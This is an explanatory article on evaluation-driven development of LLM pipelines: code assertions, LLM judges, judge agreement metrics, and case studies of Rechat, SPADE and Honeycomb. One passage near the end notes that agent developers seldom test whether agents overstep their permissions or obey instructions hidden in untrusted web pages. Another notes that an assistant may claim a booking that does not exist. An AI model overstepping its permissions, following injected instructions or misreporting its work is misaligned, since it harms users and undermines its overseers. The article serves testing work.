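# Evaluation-driven development of LLM pipelines: turning expert and user feedback into tests and LLM judges

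## What it means to build an LLM pipeline around evals

In evaluation-driven development, developers of software built on large language models (LLMs) repeatedly measure the software's output and use the results to decide what to change next. They call each such measurement an eval. The standard for a good output comes from users who complain, colleagues who try the product, or a domain expert, such as a physician or the head of a support team. Much of the work is turning these people's comments on a few dozen outputs into checks that a computer can run on thousands.

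An LLM pipeline is software that sends inputs through one or more LLM calls, often with retrieval, tools and ordinary code, to produce an output. For example, a support assistant for an online shop might answer questions about refunds. A customer writes that a new kettle leaks and asks whether they can still return it. Ordinary code looks up the order, and a search step retrieves the paragraphs of the refund policy that cover kitchen appliances. The code then inserts the message, the order and the policy paragraphs into a prompt template, which is a reusable set of instructions with gaps for the data, and sends the result to an LLM. The LLM may call a tool that issues the refund, and it writes a reply.

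A trace is the full record of one such run, including the input, intermediate steps, tool calls and output. Developers need all of it because the final reply can mislead. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. The assistant's last message may say the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

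### Why ordinary tests fall short

A conventional unit test feeds a function a fixed input and compares the result with a stored answer. This doesn't work for free text, because correct answers can be worded differently. "Yes, you have until 14 April" and "Yes, the kettle is still inside its 30-day window" may both be right for the same customer. Counting shared words doesn't help much, since "you can return it" and "you can't return it" are nearly identical. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics that score a text by its word overlap with a reference.

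Exact matching can go wrong even on numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because 96.124991… was the expected answer. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive setup.

Outputs also vary from run to run. An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally by drawing from a probability distribution. Outputs can still vary when developers set a parameter called temperature to 0, which makes the model always take the most likely token. The AI company Thinking Machines traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order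 in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a different result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost tied, a small discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the reply.

One passing run therefore proves little. If the refund assistant handles a question correctly 75% of the time, three runs will all succeed about 42% of the time (0.75³), and at least one will succeed about 98% of the time. A shop should care about the 42% figure, because its customers do not get three tries.

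### The development loop

The team starts by collecting traces from real users, or from invented questions if it has no users yet. People who know the subject read and grade them. The next step is error analysis, which means noting what went wrong in each trace, then grouping and counting the faults. Suppose the shop's support lead reads 100 traces and finds that 12 replies give the wrong deadline, 7 announce a refund that the tool never issued, and 5 ask for an order number the customer has already given. The team now has names for its faults and some idea of which to fix first.

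Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar advise in *AI Evals* that a person annotate at least 30 traces before an LLM suggests any faults, because early suggestions can bias the annotator. They then recommend continuing to about 100, or further if new traces still reveal new faults. OpenAI suggests 50 to 100 traces in *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025). These are rules of thumb from practice. Husain and Shankar, who have taught evals to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, present theirs as opinions.

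The team can fix some faults by editing the prompt, without writing a test. For example, if the prompt lacks an instruction to look for the order number in the message, the team adds one. For faults that remain after such fixes, the team writes assertions. An assertion is a function that returns pass or fail for one criterion, and a criterion is a requirement on outputs stated in plain language, such as "does not reveal personal data". The test suite consists of the stored inputs and the checks that run on the outputs after each change.

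Then the team changes the pipeline and reruns the suite. Eugene Yan, in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, likens this to the scientific method. For example, the team might hypothesize that the wrong deadlines come from a search step that retrieves last year's policy. They test this by removing the old policy from the index, with the previous version of the pipeline as the control. The rerun shows whether the deadline errors fell and whether the change broke anything else. Tests that check whether something that used to work still works are called regression tests. Anthropic expects these to pass nearly 100% of the time, while tests of a new ability should start with a low pass rate and join the regression suite once the pipeline passes them reliably.

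A test suite needs cases on both sides of each decision. If every question in it comes from a customer entitled to a refund, an assistant that grants every request will score perfectly. Anthropic's engineers ran into this problem with web search, where testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything.

After release, new test cases come from users. *Evaluation-driven development*, a guide on Google's site web.dev, suggests collecting signals (thumbs up or down, rewritten answers and abandoned sessions) and turning recurring problems into new tests.

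### Where the name comes from

Evaluation-driven development takes its name from test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test, watches it fail, and then writes the code that passes it. The guide on web.dev describes it as the same practice adapted to the uncertainty of AI. Yan keeps this order, setting success criteria before building the feature. Anthropic likewise recommends building evals for planned abilities before the pipeline has them.

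In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) define the practice as writing evaluators before features and generally advise against it. They object that an LLM can fail in endlessly many ways, so tests written in advance guard against imagined errors. They make an exception for constraints known from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, use the term more broadly to mean continuous evaluation before and after release, with results feeding back into every part of the system. OpenAI's developer documentation instead relates the approach to behaviour-driven development, which starts by describing how the system should behave.

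Anthropic disagrees with Husain and Shankar less than the labels suggest. It also tells teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which is close to what Husain and Shankar want. They still disagree about whether a test may be written before the first output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that people's criteria change as they grade, which matters to this question. If "evaluation-driven development" covers any process in which evals guide the work, whenever they were written, then it includes Husain and Shankar's own method.

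### Code, judges and people

Checks written in code take the least effort. For the refund assistant, a few lines can confirm that the refund does not exceed the price of the order, or that the database contains a refund whenever the assistant announces one. Such a check runs instantly, gives the same result every time, and needs only a few passing and failing examples to show that it works. It can detect anything that a rule can state exactly, but it works poorly when valid outputs vary. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls because the model often finds an acceptable route that the test's author did not foresee.

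An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to grade another model's output against stated criteria. It can assess tone, clarity and faithfulness to a source, and can attempt checks that code can't do, such as whether a reply explains a refusal clearly. Building and maintaining a judge costs more than the calls to it. *AI Evals* recommends having a trusted domain expert label 100 to 200 examples for each type of fault, followed by weekly maintenance. Of the examples, 10 to 20% may go into the judge's prompt and 40 to 45% are for tuning it. The rest stay unused until a final test, because a prompt tuned repeatedly on the same examples may do well on those and poorly on new ones. A team that wants judges for five faults therefore needs 500 to 1,000 labels from its expert, though one trace can supply several. This labelling work is a good reason to try code first.

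Human review is the most expensive check, and it sets the standard for the others. Reviewers also notice new kinds of faults that no existing assertion tests for. But they are slow, get tired and disagree with each other. Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to give a single domain expert the final say.

### The parts of a judge prompt

Gu and colleagues write the general form of a judge as

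E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the material to grade, C is the context around it (chiefly the prompt template), ⊕ joins the two, P is the LLM, and E is the evaluation that comes out, whether a score, a label or a sentence. Most of the design work goes into C. A judge for the refund deadline might use this prompt:

> You check replies from a shop's refund assistant. Judge only whether the return deadlines in the reply agree with the policy.
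>
> Pass: every deadline agrees with the policy, or the reply gives none.
> Fail: at least one deadline contradicts the policy.
> Unknown: the policy text does not cover this item.
>
> For example, a reply fails if it says 14 days when the policy allows 30 days for appliances.
>
> Policy: {policy}
> Order: {order}
> Reply: {reply}
>
> Give your reason in one sentence, then write Pass, Fail or Unknown.

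The prompt opens with the task and a single criterion. Anthropic and *AI Evals* both recommend a separate judge for each quality or fault, and *AI Evals* adds that a narrow judge is easier to align with an expert. The verdict definitions form a small rubric, a set of written grading guidelines. The model can answer "Unknown" instead of inventing an answer, and a person can look at those cases. The example comes from the expert's labelled traces. The evidence follows, limited to what this criterion requires, since irrelevant parts of a trace can make the verdict worse. The final line sets the answer's format so that code can read it.

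Many judges give a score from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail. Husain and Shankar advise against this because graders disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and tend to choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and because a team needs more data to detect a real change. Separate pass/fail checks for each step can show partial success without a scale. For example, they distinguish an assistant that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund from one that fails at the first step, while a single pass/fail check would give both the same result.

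A judge can also compare two outputs for the same input. In *Your mental model for AI testing*, Google's Chrome team gives the example of mottos for a friendly café. "Come get coffee" and "Your morning smile in a cup" both pass when graded separately, but a judge asked to choose between them picks the second as friendlier. Comparison therefore suits a choice between two prompts or two models, and Gu and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs agree with people more closely when comparing outputs than when scoring them. A comparison cannot show that the better output is good enough to release, so some designs add the options "both good" and "both bad". The order of the two outputs can also affect the judge's choice, which is one of several known judge biases.

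### How to measure a judge

Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which judge and expert give the same verdict, can be high even when the judge is useless. Suppose the expert grades 100 replies and finds 90 good and 10 bad. A judge that passes every reply agrees with the expert 90% of the time but catches none of the bad ones.

Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately reveals the problem. Sensitivity is the judge's pass rate on outputs the expert passed, and specificity is its fail rate on outputs the expert failed. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% (90/90) and a specificity of 0% (0/10). Some writers reverse the convention. In *AI Evals*, "positive" means that an error is present, so its true positive rate is the specificity defined here.

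Cohen's kappa puts agreement into one number after removing what chance would produce. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a paper on errors in models that read satellite images, gives the standard formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader gave verdicts at random at their usual rates. The expert passes 90% of replies and the judge passes 100%, so by chance they would both pass a reply with probability 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and both fail one with probability 0.1 × 0 = 0. That makes pₑ 0.9, the same as pₒ, so kappa is 0.

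Compare a judge that passes 81 of the 90 good replies and fails 8 of the 10 bad ones:

| Judge | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Makes some errors of both kinds | 89% | 90% | 80% | 0.53 |

By raw agreement the useless judge wins.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa is also large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and found gaps of 34 to 41 percentage points. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Gaps of this size come from lopsided labels, not from balanced labels as the paper claims. The judge's two figures imply a chance agreement of about 71%, while graders who use two labels equally often would agree by chance only 50% of the time.

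A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common bad outputs are. The second judge in the table has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. With those rates unchanged, its kappa is 0.70 if half the replies are bad, 0.53 if a tenth are, and 0.21 if one in fifty is. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticises kappa for this, and also argues that correcting for chance has no purpose when the right answer is known. It favours the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for the judge that passes everything and 85% for the second judge. The argument about chance depends on how reliable the expert's labels are. Where two experts grade the same outputs and neither is the authority, kappa is a reasonable way to compare them.

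No single number shows how much trouble a judge's mistakes will cause in use. If the second judge checks 1,000 replies of which 20 are bad, it flags 16 of the bad ones and 98 of the good ones, so about six in seven of its flags are wrong. Ten bad replies are also too few to measure its specificity precisely. If it catches 8 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 94%. *AI Evals* recommends 30 to 50 examples of each verdict in the final test where possible.

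The same two rates describe a whole set of assertions, under different names. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, count an output as passed only if every assertion in the set passes it. They then define

failure coverage = bad outputs flagged / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs flagged / all good outputs

If the set is treated as one judge, failure coverage is its specificity, and the false failure rate is one minus its sensitivity. The second judge in the table therefore has 80% failure coverage and a 10% false failure rate.

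Adding an assertion may catch more bad outputs and may also flag more good ones, but it can never lower either rate, because a single failed assertion fails the output. Ten assertions that each wrongly flag 3% of good outputs will together flag 3% if they all flag the same ones, about 26% if their errors are independent, and 30% if their errors never overlap. A team that adds a test after every complaint can end up rejecting a quarter of its good outputs, even though each test looked accurate when written.

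## Rechat and SPADE: tests in code from observed failures and prompt edits

Rechat sells software that estate agents use to manage contacts, search property listings and run marketing. In 2023 the company built an assistant called Lucy, which can create a contact, find listings or prepare an email on request. The first version ran on GPT-3.5 and was slow and often wrong. The developers would edit the prompt, try a few requests and feel that Lucy had improved. Rechat's chief technology officer, Emil Sedgh, recalls in his talk with Husain, *How to Construct Domain Specific LLM Evaluation Systems*, that nobody knew whether Lucy worked 50% or 80% of the time. An edit that helped with one kind of request was also likely to break another.

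Rechat brought in the consultant Hamel Husain, who describes the work in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (2024). The team read Lucy's traces and wrote assertions for the faults that code could detect, such as emails Lucy never sent, invalid placeholders and needlessly repeated details. By 2024 Rechat had hundreds of these tests, and it kept changing them as users exposed new faults.

### A test for leaked identifiers

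Each record in Rechat's customer database has a UUID (universally unique identifier), a string of 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups. When Lucy looks up a contact, the database returns the UUID along with the name and phone number. Lucy's prompt tells the model to keep UUIDs out of its replies, but models don't follow every instruction. Rechat therefore checks the replies as well. Its check is in JavaScript, and a Python version would look like this:

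```python
def no_exposed_uuid(reply):
    visible = re.sub(r"\{\{.*?\}\}", "", reply)
    uuid = r"[0-9a-f]{8}(-[0-9a-f]{4}){3}-[0-9a-f]{12}"
    return re.search(uuid, visible, re.IGNORECASE) is None
```

The function first deletes everything between double curly braces. Husain doesn't explain this step, but the braces presumably hold references that Rechat's software replaces before the user sees the reply. It then searches the remaining text for a group of eight hexadecimal digits, three groups of four and a group of twelve, separated by hyphens. A reply that contains "Jane Smith (3f2b8c1e-9d47-4a6b-8e21-5c0d7f9a1b34)" fails. The check needs no reference answer, so it can run on every reply. It would miss a UUID printed without hyphens.

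Other tests cover a single feature, which Husain divides into scenarios. For listing search, the scenarios are that one listing matches the request, several match, or none match. The LLM turns the request into a database query, and the assertion checks the number of results. This lets the team test the search without judging Lucy's wording. The check is weak, since a query that returns one wrong listing still passes the one-match test. Husain acknowledges that he simplified the example.

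The assertions also need inputs, and a new product has few users to supply them. Rechat had an LLM play an estate agent and write requests for each feature and scenario. For contacts, it asked the LLM for 50 pairs of instructions, where the first creates a contact and the second looks up one of the contact's details. The test runs both instructions and checks that the database returns exactly one record. The first instruction determines what the second should find, so nobody has to write an expected answer.

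Test inputs invented by an LLM can contain mistakes. In the sample pair in Rechat's prompt, the first instruction is to create a contact called John, and the second is to find John Smith's email address. If the LLM copies that mismatch, an assistant that works correctly might fail the test. The team also has to clear the test database between runs, because a second run would create a second John Smith and the lookup would return two records.

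### How the tests fit with other checks

Husain sorts evals into three levels by how much effort they take. Unit tests like these run on every code change. Review of traces by people and LLM judges takes more work, so it runs on a regular schedule. A/B tests, which compare how users behave when given different versions of the product, run only after major changes. Husain advises teams to complete a good part of the unit tests before they build a judge, because reading traces closely often uncovers additional faults that code can catch.

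Rechat ran its tests on the service that already tested its other code and charted the results in Metabase, a dashboard tool it already had. Assertions like these can also run on live traffic. When a reply fails one, the pipeline can send the error back to the model and ask for another attempt.

Husain does not expect every test to pass and calls the acceptable pass rate a product decision. A company might well release an assistant that finds the right listing 90% of the time, but not one that leaks identifiers in 10% of its replies.

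Sedgh reports that Lucy's success rate rose rapidly once the tests and trace reviews were in place, but gives no figure, and both speakers had a stake in the project. Prompting alone had not produced replies that reliably mixed text with interface elements, or handled commands that needed five or six tools. Rechat therefore also fine-tuned the model, training it further on the company's own examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tests.

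### Prompt edits as a record of faults

The UUID test enforces an instruction that was already in Lucy's prompt. Tests and prompts often overlap in this way because the quickest response to a fault is to add a line to the prompt. Over time, the prompt becomes a partial list of what has gone wrong. SPADE, the research system that measures failure coverage and false failure rate as described above, turns this list into assertions.

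The idea grew out of work with Alta, a startup whose pipeline suggests outfits. Shankar and colleagues report that users received outfits without shoes, outfits with two items of the same kind, and rain boots for a dry day. Adding instructions to the prompt was the fastest fix, but the prompt grew long and the model could still ignore any instruction in it. One edit told the model not to suggest white items for a wedding unless the client was the one getting married. SPADE turned this edit into a function that fails any response containing the word "white" if the prompt contains "wedding" but not "my wedding". The function is fast, but it passes a response that suggests an ivory dress and fails one that recommends navy because guests should avoid white.

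Shankar and colleagues work through a longer example, in which a film streaming service uses an LLM to tell each user why to watch a particular film. The developer's prompt goes through seven versions. SPADE compares each version with the one before, puts the difference into a category and derives a criterion:

| Version | Edit | Category | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a personal note, given data on the user and the film | Inclusion | The note fits this user's data |
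| 2 | Adds: use aspects of genre, cast and theme that match the user's interests | Inclusion | The note refers to those interests |
| 3 | Adds: be concise | Qualitative | The note is concise |
| 4 | Changes "concise" to at most 100 words | Count | The note has at most 100 words |
| 5 | Replaces the line from version 2: name the genre and any actors shared with films the user has seen | Inclusion | The genre appears and the shared actors are correct |
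| 6 | Adds: mention any awards or acclaim | Inclusion | The note mentions awards or acclaim |
| 7 | Adds: leave out race, ethnicity and other sensitive attributes | Exclusion | No sensitive attribute appears |

The change from version 3 to version 4 is the most useful one for testing, because code can check a word count but not concision. The criterion for version 6, as written, would wrongly fail every note about a film with no awards, although the prompt allows for such films by asking for "any" awards.

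The categories come from 19 pipelines built by users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for LLM developers. Each pipeline had between 3 and 11 prompt versions, and the tasks ranged from summarizing workouts to tutoring in statistics. Two researchers sorted the edits, revising their categories four times. About 35% of the labels were structural, meaning changes to the prompt's layout or required output format, such as JSON. The other 65% concerned content, covering steps to follow, new data, phrases to include or exclude, and qualities such as a professional tone. Some edits imply no test, such as a new placeholder for the client's gender at Alta, which produced no assertion.

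To generate assertions, SPADE has GPT-4 list criteria in plain language for each prompt edit and then write Python functions that implement them. When the researchers asked for the functions directly, in January 2024, GPT-4 left out several obvious ones. SPADE examines every edit instead of only the final prompt, partly because developers sometimes delete an instruction to save money and still expect the model to follow it.

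A function can contain ordinary code or ask an LLM a yes-or-no question. For version 5, GPT-4 wrote one of each. The first function searches the note for the name of the genre, so a note containing "sci-fi" fails if the database lists the genre as "science fiction". The second asks an LLM whether the shared actors are correct. For a vague criterion such as concision, GPT-4 may write several functions, for example one that allows up to three sentences, one that allows up to 25 words and one that asks an LLM. The 25-word version would reject most notes that meet the 100-word limit in version 4.

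GPT-4 also sometimes wrote the wrong kind of check. To test whether replies followed the instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, it wrote code that searched them for words such as "unrelated".

### Choosing which assertions to keep

A few prompt versions can yield more than 50 candidate assertions, many of them duplicates or plainly wrong. Keeping them all is useless because, in the researchers' tests, at least one candidate always failed every output, so the full set flagged every good output along with the bad ones.

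SPADE therefore looks for the smallest acceptable set. Let F′ be the assertions it keeps. The developer labels a sample of outputs as good or bad, and sets a floor α and a ceiling τ. The problem is then to

minimize the number of assertions in F′

subject to failure coverage(F′) ≥ α and false failure rate(F′) ≤ τ

This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. If the floor is 100% and the ceiling is 0, no assertion that flags a good output can be used, and the task is to find the fewest remaining assertions that together flag every bad output. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Repeatedly choosing the assertion that catches the most remaining faults is faster but can select more assertions than necessary. For example, suppose that, of six bad outputs, assertion A flags 1, 2 and 3, B flags 4, 5 and 6, and C flags 1, 2, 4 and 5. This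 method picks C first and then needs both A and B to catch 3 and 6, although A and B would have been enough. Trying every possible set is also impractical, since 50 candidates give about 10¹⁵ sets.

SPADE writes the problem as an integer linear program, a form for which efficient general-purpose solvers exist. Let xⱼ be 1 if the set includes assertion j and 0 if not. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if assertion j flags output i, which SPADE finds out beforehand by running every assertion on every output. The program minimizes Σxⱼ under these constraints:

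- uᵢ ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ for every bad output i
- Σuᵢ ≥ α × (number of bad outputs)
- zᵢ ≥ aᵢⱼxⱼ for every good output i and every assertion j
- Σzᵢ ≤ τ × (number of good outputs)

All the variables are 0 or 1. The first constraint lets uᵢ equal 1 only if some chosen assertion flags bad output i, so the sum of the uᵢ cannot exceed the number of faults caught. The third forces zᵢ to 1 if any chosen assertion flags good output i, so the sum of the zᵢ is the number of false alarms. In the researchers' tests, the solver took at most 1.2 seconds.

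Their pipeline for reviewing code changes had 44 candidate assertions, 60 good outputs and 16 bad ones. The chosen set of assertions had to catch at least 60% of the bad outputs, which meant 10, and could flag at most 25% of the good ones, which meant 15. The solver found two assertions that together caught exactly 10 bad outputs and flagged no good ones.

That answer is optimal for the sample, but the solver dropped an assertion that checked whether the review was about the right code change. Once the set reaches the floor, an extra assertion only makes it larger. An assertion also looks useless if the sample contains no example of the fault it detects, which is likely when a developer has labelled only a few dozen outputs.

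### Subsumption

For small samples, the researchers added a rule based on what the assertions mean. One assertion subsumes another if every output that fails the second also fails the first. For example, a check that the output is a JSON list with at least two items subsumes a check that it is a JSON list. The subsumed check can be removed because the other check catches every failure it would catch.

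The program now minimizes the number of assertions kept plus the number of dropped assertions that no kept assertion subsumes. Dropping a unique assertion lowers the first count by one and raises the second by one, so the total doesn't fall. Only removing redundant assertions lowers it. The floor and ceiling still apply.

GPT-4 judges which assertions subsume others. SPADE then checks these judgments against the sample, rejecting a claim that assertion A subsumes assertion B if any output passes A but fails B. The researchers checked the remaining claims by hand and found 82% correct on average, ranging from 68% to 90% across pipelines. A wrong claim can cause the team to lose a useful test. The researchers did not measure how many true cases GPT-4 missed, but a missed case only leaves a redundant test in the set.

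The problem becomes easy when there are no labelled outputs. SPADE draws an arrow from each assertion to those it subsumes, and keeps the assertions that no arrow points to.

### Results on nine pipelines

Shankar and colleagues tested SPADE on nine pipelines with about 75 labelled outputs each. They compared it with a simpler method that keeps every assertion whose own false failure rate is at most 25%. Added up and averaged over the nine pipelines, their results are:

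| Method | Assertions kept, of 416 | Mean false failure rate | Mean failure coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter each assertion separately | 235 | 32% | over 99% |
| SPADE without subsumption | 18 | 12% | 75% |
| SPADE with subsumption | 168 | 10% | 93% |

In the paper's summary, SPADE with subsumption has 14% fewer assertions and a 21% lower false failure rate, but these figures are differences in percentage points. The mean share of candidate assertions kept fell from 56% to 42%, and the mean false failure rate fell by about two thirds, from 32% to 10%.

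The simpler method does badly because the assertions' false alarms add up. In a startup's outfit pipeline, it kept 67 assertions that each wrongly flagged at most a quarter of the good outfits but together flagged 88% of them.

The summary does not mention the loss of coverage. For the outfit pipeline, SPADE with subsumption brought the false failure rate down to 22%, but failure coverage fell from 97% to 62%, so more than a third of the bad outfits got through. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to flagged outputs. A team can tolerate many false alarms if the model just tries again, but not if a stylist has to review each flagged output.

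There are also reasons to expect worse results on new outputs. The researchers measured both rates on the same outputs they had used to choose the assertions, so SPADE could not exceed the ceiling. They had also drawn on six of the nine pipelines to develop the taxonomy. The outfit startup supplied its own examples, but the researchers labelled the rest, and for six pipelines they had ChatGPT generate the inputs. Some of these samples were probably too uniform, since in the pipeline that writes welcome emails, a single assertion flagged all 55 bad emails and none of the 43 good ones.

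The evidence of SPADE's wider use is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that SPADE generated assertions for over 2,000 pipelines, but the body of the paper describes over 2,000 runs of a public web app that generated candidate assertions without selecting among them. Most runs involved a single prompt version, so they had no edit history to examine. Users downloaded the assertions in 48 runs, but they could also copy them from the screen, and the researchers did not track copying. The outfit startup provides better evidence of use, since it ran SPADE's assertions on tens of thousands of outputs a day.

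Versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024 wrote all these assertions. Shankar and colleagues expected later models to need less guidance. A better model should write fewer broken functions, but the team would still have to choose which assertions to keep.

### Requirements that no edit records

A more lasting limitation of prompt edits is that developers correct only the faults they notice. They have no reason to write down a requirement that the model already meets unasked. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising on trips and describing products. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

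The researchers then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made outputs 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Tests drawn from prompt edits would miss this change because nobody had needed to ask for skimmable text.

Performance fell by as much as 19% as the list of requirements in the prompt grew, so putting every requirement there is not a good remedy. Adding tests to the suite doesn't cause this drop, and Yang and colleagues recommend testing the important requirements whether or not the prompt states them.

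Many edits aren't repairs in the first place. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) classified the code changes in which developers had altered a prompt, and found that 59.7% were feature development and only 18.9% were bug fixes. SPADE can still turn the instructions for a new feature into assertions. But these reflect what a developer expected to matter, which is the kind of test Husain and Shankar warn against. People can instead grade outputs before anyone generates assertions, an approach that Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues compared with SPADE in *Who Validates the Validators?*

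### Criteria from a single prompt

Later research mostly starts from the current prompt, which every team has, rather than its history. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,087 prompts that developers had shared on LangChain's public hub, along with 12,623 criteria for their outputs. GPT-4o drafted a list of criteria for each prompt, added what it had missed, and removed items that were wrong, redundant or hard to check. The researchers reviewed the lists for 200 prompts and removed fewer than 0.2 criteria per list on average. They concede that the lists may not capture what the developers wanted.

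They also trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to write such criteria. They scored each model by converting each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and measuring how closely the model's list matched the reference list. The small models scored 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, while GPT-4o scored 0.68 when writing the list in one step. This comparison favours the small models, because they had trained on lists from the same three-step process that produced the reference lists. It shows that a small model can learn to imitate that process, but not that developers would prefer its lists. The Mistral model took 2.6 seconds on average, against 8.7 for GPT-4o, which could help a team that wants new criteria after every edit.

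*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) generates test inputs rather than checks. It uses GPT-5 to extract rules about the output from a prompt, then writes inputs meant to challenge each rule. It also reverses each rule and writes inputs for the reversed version. For instance, one prompt asks for a word's part of speech and allows only the tag, such as NN for a noun. Reversing that rule led to a test with the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, so a model might explain its answer instead of giving only the tag.

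Across 22 prompts and four models, these inputs led to more rule violations than inputs GPT-5 generated without the extracted rules, and inputs from the reversed rules led to the most. An LLM judge checked only whether the output obeyed the prompt, so a model that tagged a verb as a noun would pass. About 11% of the extracted rules had no basis in the prompt, so a developer should read the rules before relying on the tests.

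### Code checks in 2026

Tests in code have remained in use as models have improved. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests that replace the LLM with prewritten replies and then run assertions on the trace. Because the replies are fixed, a failure indicates a problem in the surrounding code, such as a tool call that never reached the email server. The evidence for this method comes from case studies, with no measured comparison.

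*Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaces the LLM judge with code, because LLM judges are expensive and it is hard to see how they reach a verdict. An LLM writes many Python functions that score a response, and a filter removes functions that are too similar to earlier ones. The filter compares the text of the functions, so it could miss two that do the same thing in different ways, which is the kind of redundancy that SPADE's subsumption rule looks for.

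*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that developers of AI agents still rely mainly on conventional regression tests. They test much less systematically whether an agent oversteps its permissions, obeys instructions hidden in an untrusted web page, or goes wrong over several tool calls.

Teams could automate more of this checking than they do. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined the standing instructions that developers write for coding agents and found that 62.9% of those with observable results could be turned into automatic checks. For the rest, a team needs a person who can judge the output, or an LLM judge that has learned that person's standard.

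## Honeycomb: a judge built from one expert's written critiques

Honeycomb sells software that engineers use to find out why their systems are slow or failing. Engineers query telemetry, the records a running system produces about itself. In May 2023 the company released Query Assistant, which uses an LLM to turn a plain-language request into a query. Majors and Carter give the example "slow endpoints by status code" in *Observability in the Age of AI*. The feature is mainly for new users, who can describe what they want but don't know how to write the query.

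At first the team counted a request as a success if the resulting query ran, which code can check. Phillip Carter, a product manager who helped build the feature, recalls in o11ycast's *Ep. #79, AI and Otel* that grouping requests, errors and outputs in a table showed the team within about three minutes what was going wrong. One common fault was a query that counted the distinct values of two columns, although the operation takes only one. The team wrote code to repair these queries by keeping only the first non-text column. The code also logged each repair, so the team could see whether the fault was common enough to justify changing the prompt.

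But a query can run and still answer the wrong question. Husain, who consulted for Honeycomb, built an LLM judge to catch such queries, with Carter as the domain expert. He describes the work in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024) and calls the method critique shadowing.

### Critique shadowing

Husain first chooses one person whose judgment defines a good output. A single expert keeps the verdicts consistent, though some teams need several, as the field studies below describe. He warns developers against taking the role themselves, or giving it to a manager because it is convenient, unless the person chosen knows the subject well.

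The next step is to assemble varied inputs. Husain combines features and scenarios, as he did at Rechat, and adds types of user. In his example, an irritated customer asks a shop's AI assistant about an order number that doesn't exist. An LLM can write the customer's message, but the team must make sure the number is missing from the database, and the actual pipeline must produce the reply.

The expert then marks each output pass or fail, based on whether it achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique that a new employee could understand. For instance, an assistant that cancels a flight on request passes, but the expert notes in the critique that it should have asked for confirmation first. Husain puts everything the expert needs on one screen, including details such as the customer's subscription or the stock level at the time.

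If this review exposes obvious faults, the team fixes them and the expert reviews new outputs. Husain builds the judge only when the pipeline is fairly stable.

### The slowest trace

The Honeycomb judge's prompt contains a description of the query language, guidelines and three worked examples with Carter's critiques, followed by the new request and the query to grade. The judge must write its critique before its verdict. An LLM writes one token at a time, so the critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

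In one example, the user's request is "show me slowest trace". A trace here is the record of one request's path through a customer's software. Query Assistant wrote a query that took the largest value of `duration_ms`, sorted the results in descending order and kept one. Carter failed it because it didn't group the data by `trace.trace_id`. The query therefore showed the maximum duration over time, without identifying the trace. With invented numbers, the difference looks like this:

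```
Without grouping:            4,200 ms
Grouped by trace.trace_id:   trace 7f3a, 4,200 ms
```

A judge might pass the first version because it runs and the maximum, sorting and limit all look right. In his critique, Carter accepts those parts, names the missing one and explains what the user would see without it. The judge can apply the same reasoning to a request for the customer with the most errors, which needs grouping by customer. Given only a "fail", the model might wrongly infer that the limit of one result was the problem.

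In another example, a query for hourly counts covered a single hour, and Carter failed it because he wanted at least ten hours, enough to show a pattern. That requirement is Carter's view of what would be useful, not a rule of the query language, and a judge could hardly have guessed it.

Husain finds that most faults in judge prompts come from poor examples. Some have no critique or a very short one, some are too similar to each other, and some omit information the expert had when grading.

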